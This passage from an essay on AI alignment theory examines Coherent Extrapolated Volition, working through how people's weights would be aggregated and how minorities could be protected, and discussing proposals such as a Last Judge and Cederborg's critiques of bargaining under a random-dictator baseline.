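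Yudkowsky could answer that extrapolation would change the men's minds, and here it probably would. He also accepts much of Baum's argument, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Different versions of the initial dynamic might lead to different lasting results or all to the same one, so he suggests that a CEV could survey them to see whether one stands out. If several were satisfactory by their own standards, he would accept any that gave people a nice place to live.

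Baum, by contrast, thinks the case for consulting society is weaker if designers who do so have to make much the same ethical choices as designers who program in their own values. The two therefore disagree less about whether the starting weights can affect the result than about how serious a problem that would be. I think Baum is right to worry when the possible results differ over who counts, because the men in the example might be satisfied with either result, but the women would not be.

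### Averaging proposals until they settle

Whether the starting weights matter also depends on the rule for changing them. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and other people's. In *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed a similar model in which the weights express people's respect for one another.

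To apply this to a CEV, let each party propose how to divide the total weight. The AI averages the proposals, counting each in proportion to its author's current share. The result becomes the new set of shares, and the AI averages the same proposals again. With two parties, A and B,

A's new share = (A's share × what A proposes for A) + (B's share × what B proposes for A)

Suppose A proposes that A should have all the weight, and B proposes an equal split. If they start with half each, A's share after one round is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and after two it is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. B's share halves every round, so A's share approaches 1. Even if B starts with 99% of the weight, B has less than 0.1% after ten rounds.

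The result changes if A is willing to give B 20%. The table shows A's share after each round, with B proposing an equal split throughout.

| | A offers B nothing | A offers B nothing | A offers B 20% | A offers B 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Round 1 | 75% | 50.5% | 53% | 77% |
| Round 2 | 87.5% | 75.3% | 65.9% | 73.1% |
| Round 3 | 93.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% | 71.9% |
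| Round 4 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

When A offers 20% and B offers 50%, the shares settle at five-sevenths for A and two-sevenths for B, whatever they were at the start. A still ends up with more because A offers less. At those shares, each passes on one-seventh of the total every round and receives the same amount back.

*The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) shows that, in general, the starting weights eventually stop mattering if a chain of positive weights leads from every party to every other and the shares do not cycle. They could cycle if one party gave everything to two others and both gave everything back. When there are only two parties, they end up with equal influence only if each gives the other the same weight. If A and B each gave the other 1%, they would eventually have half each, but if A started with 90%, it would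 still have about 83% after ten rounds.

Wolitzky's three-person example shows that proposing equal shares doesn't guarantee receiving one. The first person proposes a third for everyone. The second proposes half for the first and half for herself, and the third proposes a quarter for the second and three-quarters for himself. The shares settle at 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11, so the only person who proposed equal shares for all three gets the least.

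If A and B each propose giving themselves all the weight, their weights never change, so whoever chose the starting weights also chose the final ones. Baum's worry is fully justified in that case. Yudkowsky's hope is more reasonable when everyone is willing to give the others some weight.

Averaging would also change the outcome for the men and women. If 40% of the men propose half the weight for women and the rest propose none, the men offer women 20% on average, while the women offer men half. These offers match the last two columns of the table, so women end up with about 29% whether or not they had any weight at the start. A majority vote would give them either nothing or half. Averaging stops the men from keeping women out by voting first, but women never reach equality because the proposals to give them nothing still count.

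### What B agreed to

B might reasonably object to the repeated rounds. She proposed an equal split, and one round of averaging gives her a quarter, a compromise between her proposal and A's. Later rounds treat her proposal as if it also gave A half of her say over how to divide the weight. But she may want A to have a fair share of the world's resources without trusting A to decide what is fair.

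Repeating the rounds makes more sense if the weights express trust in other people's judgement about who should decide. Even then, A's low opinion of B counts against B again in every round, although B has learned nothing new about A's reasons.

The number of rounds is therefore an important choice. After one round, the starting weights still have a large effect. A has 75% after starting with half, and 95% after starting with 90%. After many rounds the starting weights have almost no effect, but a party that offers nothing can take everything from one that offers something. An extrapolated B would probably foresee this and offer A half only if A offered her half in return. The basic model uses fixed proposals, but the AI could allow conditional ones like this.

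### When 80% would exclude 20%

Yudkowsky worried about what would happen if only 20% of people cared about kindness, even after extrapolation. He did not expect the other 80% to vote for their own misery, but they might let anyone with enough computing power do anything with it, including creating and torturing innocent minds, because this would not harm the 80%. They might also rewrite the initial dynamic to count only themselves, or make sure the 20% grew up to be selfish too.

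He admitted that, as he then understood CEV, "this is a real possibility". He thought extrapolation might go far enough to reach a kinder humanity, but he refused to build in a rule against disenfranchisement. Such a rule would add complexity, might be mistaken, and might forbid something that made more sense than the programmers realised. He saw little point in asking humanity at all if the programmers kept adjusting the procedure until it gave the results they wanted.

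However, this fits badly with his own advice that an initial dynamic should not begin with irreversible steps already taken. Once the 80% had removed everyone else, perhaps nobody with any weight would want to let the others back in. The initial dynamic would have let people take that step in the first round, even though it would not have taken it itself.

Averaging the proposed weights wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 80% of people want to count only their own group and the other 20% want to count everyone equally. The smaller group's share falls from 20% to 4% after one round and 0.8% after two. If the selfish group is instead the 20%, its share rises to 36%, then about 49%, then 59%, and eventually approaches 100%. A majority vote would have stopped them, so in this case averaging is more dangerous than voting.

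### Moral commitments in a different place

Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik argue that combining people's views moves moral commitments to another part of the design instead of removing them, which gives a more general reason to doubt that designers can avoid such choices.

Their example is an AI that has to decide whether to take down a post containing the war photograph "Napalm Girl". The photograph shows a naked child, who is now an adult, but it also documents the horrors of war and has great historical importance. The AI has to identify what matters morally, compare the options, and decide which are permissible. If preserving history matters most, leaving the post up may be the only permissible option. If the AI instead gives removal 3 points and leaving the post up 4, and permits any option with a positive score, both are permissible.

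Baum and Slavkovik argue that designers who follow the public's view must still make moral decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation, and that a learned model or a poorly defined procedure can make those decisions hard to see. This is a danger with a CEV that resets its own weights. Nearly everyone would notice a rule that gave women 29% of the weight, but fewer would notice that a method of averaging led to the same result.

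Baum reports that Mahendra Prasad calls a similar difficulty the "democratic imposition problem". The problem is how a democratic procedure can be legitimate when whoever designs it has to impose some values.

These arguments count against the claim that a CEV would be morally neutral, but they are weaker against the claim that provisional weights are better than permanent ones. Yudkowsky can agree that the programmers impose something and still prefer a procedure that lets other people correct it. But that defence works only if the people with the most reason to want a correction keep enough influence to get one.

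### Limits on reweighting

Lehrer (1997), in *Consensus, Negotiation and Mediation*, considers people who give everyone else zero weight because they fear that others will co-opt them in a negotiation. If everyone does this, the group cannot reach a consensus. He suggests adding a "default referee", who receives some weight from everyone and gives some to everyone.

Suppose the 80% and the 20% each pass a tenth of their weight to a referee every round, and the referee returns it in proportion to their numbers. If each group keeps the rest for itself, their shares settle at 80% and 20% whatever the starting weights (leaving out the small amount the referee holds). But if the smaller group divides the rest equally among everyone while the larger group still keeps its own, the smaller group ends up with about 2%, which is just the kind of co-option that Lehrer's negotiators fear.

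The referee's division can also determine the final shares. If the two groups give each other nothing and the referee divides the returned weight 70 to 30, the final shares are 70% and 30%. The programmers would have to choose that division, so they would again be choosing the weights.

A simpler limit would prevent any rewrite from reducing a person's share of the total below half its starting value. The 20% would then always have at least 10%. The limit should apply to shares of the total, because the 80% could otherwise dilute the 20% by admitting new members who agreed with the majority. If the newcomers had four times as much weight as the whole original population, the 20% would be left with 4%, even though no one had removed them.

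Such a limit would make the starting weights matter permanently, including any that were wrong, and it could stop people from admitting a very large group that deserved to be included. The limit is easier to defend if the designers start with equal weights for everyone alive than if they start with a small group of their own choosing.

### Testing different starting weights

The designers could also have the AI calculate what would happen from many different starting weights before it acted on any of them. It might try equal weights, weights based on each person's stake, and several ways of including children. If all of these led to the same final weights, there would be little reason to argue about the starting weights. If not, the designers would learn which disagreements changed the result.

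If one way of extrapolating people produced no coherent answer, Yudkowsky would let the AI try another, as long as it tried only a few, looked only for coherence, and accepted a satisfactory answer instead of searching for the best one. These restrictions matter for weights too, because designers who tried a thousand starting weights and kept the result they liked best would have chosen the result themselves.

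Checking that every set of starting weights leads to the same result does not rule out a terrible result. If A wants everything and B wants to share, A ends up with everything whatever weights they start with, so the process passes the test. The test would need to be combined with a limit on how much anyone can lose.

The designers should also decide in advance what the AI will do if the results differ. Under majority voting, starting with only men and starting with everyone lead to opposite results. Going back to the designers' original choice would reward them for choosing a narrow start. It would be safer to fall back on the start that includes the people in dispute, with a cap on their combined share if they could outnumber everyone else. If including them is a mistake, the others can still vote to correct it, but people left out by mistake can't vote themselves back in.

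## Protecting minorities, and guarding against hostile ones

Once people can change their own weights, a majority can vote to take away a minority's weights, and Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of humanity might do this to the other 20%. A list of rights that no majority can override would be an obvious protection, but he refused to build one into the initial dynamic.

### Why there is no bill of rights

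Suppose the programmers want to guarantee that nobody tortures anyone, whatever the majority prefers. The AI can find this right only in people's minds, so it would have to take the programmers' word for it. In the questions at the end of his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky says he sees no way to build in such a guarantee without taking over the world. His imaginary al-Qaeda programmers would have their own list of rights, and would object to his as strongly as he would to theirs.

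He also thought that if he set down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that the extrapolated people would adopt a bill of rights themselves and might make it binding on every later system. He even expected them to say afterwards that he should never have left such rights to a vote.

This argument is stronger against a list of ten rights than against a single right. If each right independently had a 70% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct only about 3% of the time, but a programmer could be much surer of a ban on torture. Yudkowsky could answer that the al-Qaeda programmers are also sure of the rights they chose. But his own test for good advice was whether enemies would give it to each other, and a ban on torture seems to pass, since each side would want the other side's AI to include it.

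### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky suggests that, in place of rights, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he writes. He thinks that if the programmers switch a CEV off, humanity is no worse off than before. He leaves open whether a judge would be necessary, and warns that setting one up safely would be difficult.

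Arbital illustrates the difficulty with the ancient Greeks. If they had built a CEV and looked at the result, they might have rejected a good future for containing too few glorious deaths in battle, but if they hadn't looked, a flaw in the program might have turned their world into paperclips. The article suggests that the programmers should learn nothing if the answer is no, for example by putting the volunteer who checks the result in a room with explosives that a "no" would set off. Looking could also be dangerous, because a simulated future might contain things that take over the mind of whoever sees them.

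A single yes or no is also a clumsy way to protect a minority. If the predicted future is wonderful for 99% of people and dreadful for the other 1%, the judge cannot ask for the same future without the dreadful part, and the better it is for the 99%, the harder it will be to refuse.

The programmers could have the AI extrapolate the judge first, so that a wiser version of her decides. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what would happen if an AI successfully pursued a proposed goal, examines this idea in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023). In one scenario, the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so their attempt to extrapolate a man called Steve produces a mind based on something subtly different. This mind sees that the AI's goal is bad, but it also knows that it did not come from a human being, and it feels too uneasy to overrule a human project. The real Steve doesn't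 object because he never understood the problem.

That scenario is rather contrived, but Cederborg has simpler ones. The switch might not work, or a judge might keep saying no, and sensible people who feared a rival project might assume that the judge was faulty and disable it. He doesn't oppose having a judge, but he compares one to a seat belt, which becomes dangerous if the driver believes it makes every crash harmless.

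### The libertarian objection

Christian Rovner, one of the questioners in Yudkowsky's paper, disliked the idea that a CEV could coerce individuals at all. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share that idea. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." He saw libertarianism as a refusal to impose on others, so he didn't see how it could be an imposition.

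Yudkowsky replied that a rule leaving everyone in charge of themselves is still a rule for everyone, and that programmers who chose it in advance would be imposing libertarianism on humankind. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that permits coercion. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the slightest contact without consent, but was no longer sure. He settled the matter with the same one-way hatch argument he had used for infants, saying that he would start with an individual procedure if it could turn into a collective one but not the reverse.

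The hatch is a good reason not to divide the whole future into private domains at the start. It is a weaker reason to refuse Rovner any protection, because a majority that has already destroyed or rewritten a minority can't reverse that either. A rule that protected only people's bodies and minds would leave nearly everything else to the collective procedure. The designers could also let each person give up this protection later, so it wouldn't have to be permanent.

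### The three-stage check

The later Arbital article gives a more elaborate answer to the threat from a majority. It imagines that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would still want to own artificial people as slaves, and would enjoy it so much that the strongest objections of the other 10% could not outweigh their wishes. In this scenario, the people who fund, build or permit the AI belong to the 10%. They could refuse to run the CEV, since being fair to the 90% would mean being unfair to the artificial people. The article looks for a way for them to refuse without taking over the world themselves.

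The AI first extrapolates everyone alive, with equal weight, as though nobody would check the result. If any of the extrapolated people worry about the check, the AI deletes that worry. Otherwise they might adjust their wishes to pass the check, and the check would shape the result that the contributors are supposed to judge.

The AI then extrapolates only the contributors and weights them by how much they contributed. The article suggests measuring contribution by some mixture of what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. The contributors can approve or reject the result, but they can't amend it. The AI also removes any thought that they might get something better by rejecting it, so they have to decide whether the result is too horrible to allow, even if they would have preferred something else.

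If the contributors approve the result, the AI goes ahead. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore other people's volitions and welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors vote on this result too. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely, and its builders rethink their plans or follow a course they agreed on beforehand.

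| Step | Whose volitions count | Weight | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate everyone | All living people | Equal | The AI has a result to check |
| Check | Contributors | By contribution | Run it, or go to the fallback |
| Fallback | All living people, minus the parts that would ignore others | Equal before the removal | The AI has a new result to check |
| Second check | Contributors | By contribution | Run it, or shut down |

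For example, suppose 90 people each favor owning artificial people with a strength of 1, and the other 10 each oppose it with a strength of 4. Ownership wins by 90 to 40, and the contributors reject that result. If 80 of the 90 wanted ownership only because of the parts that the AI now discards, ownership loses by 40 to 10. All 100 people still have the same nominal weight, but 80 of them no longer have any effective weight on this question.

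The article doesn't say how much those 80 people should count on other questions. The AI could rescale their remaining wishes to fill the whole range from 0 to 1, which would give them full influence over everything else. If it didn't, someone who cared about little except her own power would hardly count.

Arbital calls the filter poetic justice. If Alice demands that the AI include the part of her that would ignore everyone else, the contributors can reply that by her own standards they may ignore that part of her. This is a good answer to Alice, but it doesn't justify denying a vote in the check to a subsistence farmer who had no money to give and may never have heard of the project. Judging people's contributions relative to what they could have done would help a poor donor, but not someone who had no way to contribute. Meanwhile, a billionaire who paid for most of the work could have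 enough weight to reject the result alone.

The contributors can only choose between the original result, the fallback and a shutdown, which limits their extra influence to 1.6 bits, as much as Yudkowsky would allow programmers who try three versions. They also have a reasonable claim to some extra power, since people who would regret having built something shouldn't have to switch it on. But they could use it to stop a future that everyone else would welcome, perhaps because it took away privileges they couldn't bear to lose. And if the majority's plan would ruin a small minority that includes no contributors, the check protects that minority only if the contributors care about it.

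A second panel, drawn at random from people who had contributed nothing, would make the procedure fairer. It too could only approve or reject the plan. But it would also lead to more mistaken shutdowns. If each panel had an independent 10% chance of rejecting a sound plan, the plan would survive both 81% of the time, compared with 90% for one panel.

### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

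Hostile minorities can be a danger as well as selfish majorities. Cederborg found that another part of the Arbital proposal would let a tiny group of hateful people dominate everyone else, even though none of them had extra weight.

The problem comes from the parliament of moral theories that Bostrom described in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009). The theories' delegates bargain as if an option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, but *Moral Uncertainty* explains that the option with the most votes always wins. Without this pretence, a majority sure of winning would have no reason to offer anyone else anything. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord also favour a version in which an option's chance depends on its votes, in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021).

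This is fairly safe for moral theories, because they seldom demand that other theories suffer. Some people do want other people to suffer. If people replace the theories, each delegate has to bargain as if a random person would become dictator whenever the talks failed. Arbital gives an example in which 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else. Compared with nothing at all, which scores 0, hell is worth −100 to the others, and the best future they could make for themselves is worth +1. If there is no agreement, they can expect

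0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01

They would therefore prefer letting the hostile 1% use the whole universe as it pleased to taking the risk, so long as it left them no worse off than 0.

Halving the hostile group's weight changes the calculation to 0.005 × (−100) + 0.995 × 1 = 0.495. The others would now insist on keeping about half of what they could have had. That is a big improvement, but it depends on hell being only 100 times as bad as the good future is good. If a superintelligence could create something worth −1,000,000, one hostile person in a million, or about 8,200 people today, would be enough to bring the baseline back to roughly zero. Choosing a different common scale wouldn't help, because the comparison is between two outcomes for the same person.

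Cederborg's own example, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), is a small group of fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. They would give up a small chance of inflicting it for a large chance of inflicting a lesser one. The heretics' delegates agree to the lesser punishment because they negotiate as if the outcome might be decided by drawing lots, which would give the fanatics a chance of winning. The lesser punishment can be almost unimaginably bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. But the outcome is actually decided by a vote, which the fanatics would have lost if the delegates had not made the deal.

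Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates, though *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes him saying he had no full account of what that would cover. A ban wouldn't stop the fanatics, because they sincerely want the punishment and aren't threatening it to get something else. The worse the punishment they want, the more the others will give up to avoid it.

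The figure of −0.01 is the least that the others would accept, and they might do better. Suppose 100 people, one of them hostile, use Nash's formula. The other 99 lose in proportion to the share of the universe he takes. The danger is greatest from people who want very little except to see others suffer. If owning everything would please him as much as creating hell, he gets only 2%. If it would please him a twentieth as much, he gets about 21%. If it would please him only a hundredth as much, he will settle for nothing less than the whole universe.

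In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem was not smart enough to implement a CEV, and acknowledged that he might be one of those people.

### Choosing a safer baseline

Dropping the lottery would not be enough to solve the problem. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg considers a united 51% who would mildly like to hurt the other 49%. If a majority can always win, they can do so even though they care little about it. A quota or a proportional veto would limit the majority's power. Adding up preferences would also help, since 49 people who each lose 1 would outweigh 51 people who each gain 0.01.

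But some ways of adding preferences create another kind of tyrant. Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants exactly one future and considers all the others equally worthless. Suppose there are 10²¹ possible futures, and everyone else likes half of them and dislikes the rest. If the AI gives everyone's preferences the same variance, Bob's favourite is worth about 32 billion units to him. The other 8.2 billion people can lose at most 2 units each, or about 16 billion in total, so Bob gets his way even if they all hate it. Range normalisation would prevent this, because Bob could then gain no more than any other person could lose.

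The parties could instead bargain from the world as it is, with the AI switched off if they fail to agree. The fanatics would then have no chance of creating a hell, so nobody would have to make concessions to them to prevent it. Rae's objection to unanimity applies here too, since people who are already hungry or oppressed would have to negotiate from that position.

A stricter proposal keeps the lottery but allows only options that make nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that no such option exists for a large population, because anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make someone worse off. For example, a fanatic might think that any future in which a powerful AI leaves heretics alone is worse than one without the AI.

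### Ignoring hostile wishes

Cederborg would instead change which preferences the AI considers. Under his rule, a preference about Steve counts only if it shows concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. Everyone gets the same protection. The fanatics' wish for a larger share of the universe can still count, but their wish to punish Steve does not.

The effect on the random-dictator baseline is large. If a hostile dictator could take everything but couldn't hurt anyone, the others would get 0 when he won the lottery, and their baseline would be 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, compared with 0.495 if he kept his hostile wishes and lost half his weight.

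Cederborg thinks this means giving up on an AI that does what a group wants. He imagines Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else would prefer him to be different, they all feel equally strongly, and nobody has views about autonomy. An AI that followed the group would change Dave, while one that gave him real influence over wishes about himself would leave him alone. The two aims can therefore conflict, but real people often care about autonomy, so an extrapolated humanity might choose Cederborg's rule for itself.

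Deciding which wishes are about Steve is harder. A neighbour who wants all the farmland may not be thinking of Steve at all, but Steve will starve if the neighbour gets it. A fanatic may believe that torment is good for Steve's soul, and so claim to be concerned for his wellbeing. The AI could deal with the fanatic by using Steve's own considered view of what is good for him, but it would need some other rule for the farmland.

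The rule also favors one side of a moral dispute. The AI could still restrain a murderer, because his possible victims want to live. But it would ignore any wish to punish him for punishment's own sake, though some thoughtful people may still have that wish after long reflection. Cederborg considers influence of this kind necessary for safety but doesn't claim it is sufficient.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi proposed a similar exclusion for his weighted sum, leaving out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality does not. The Arbital fallback also excludes parts of people rather than whole people, but it excludes more. For example, someone who wants to own artificial people may bear them no malice but not care what happens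 to them. Harsanyi would still count that wish, while the fallback would exclude it. Like Harsanyi's exclusion, Cederborg's rule may not protect the artificial people, because nobody in the extrapolation base can disapprove on behalf of minds that do not yet exist.

### Rights and personal vetoes

Fixed rights don't require the AI to sort good motives from bad ones. If a right prevented any outcome worse than −1, the baseline in the Arbital example would rise to 0.98. But it is hard to write rights that a superintelligence couldn't get around. Cederborg warns that a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve could attack whatever he cared about. A ban on torturing Steve would not stop it from destroying everything he loved. Rights are therefore safer as a backup to a rule that stops the AI from adopting the wish to hurt him.

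Each person could also have a veto over what the AI does to her own body and mind. Fanatics couldn't use such a veto against heretics. It would protect Dave and give Rovner most of what he asked for, but it wouldn't protect Steve's farmland.

Even narrow vetoes can leave everyone worse off. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) describes a prude and a man with racier tastes who have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt the other man. The other man would enjoy reading it, but would most like the prude to have to read it. If each decides only what he reads, the other man reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude read it.

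They could reach the outcome they both prefer if the AI let people waive their vetoes. But under a random-dictator baseline, the heretics would also waive theirs, to avoid something worse. So designers would have to remove that baseline before allowing waivers.
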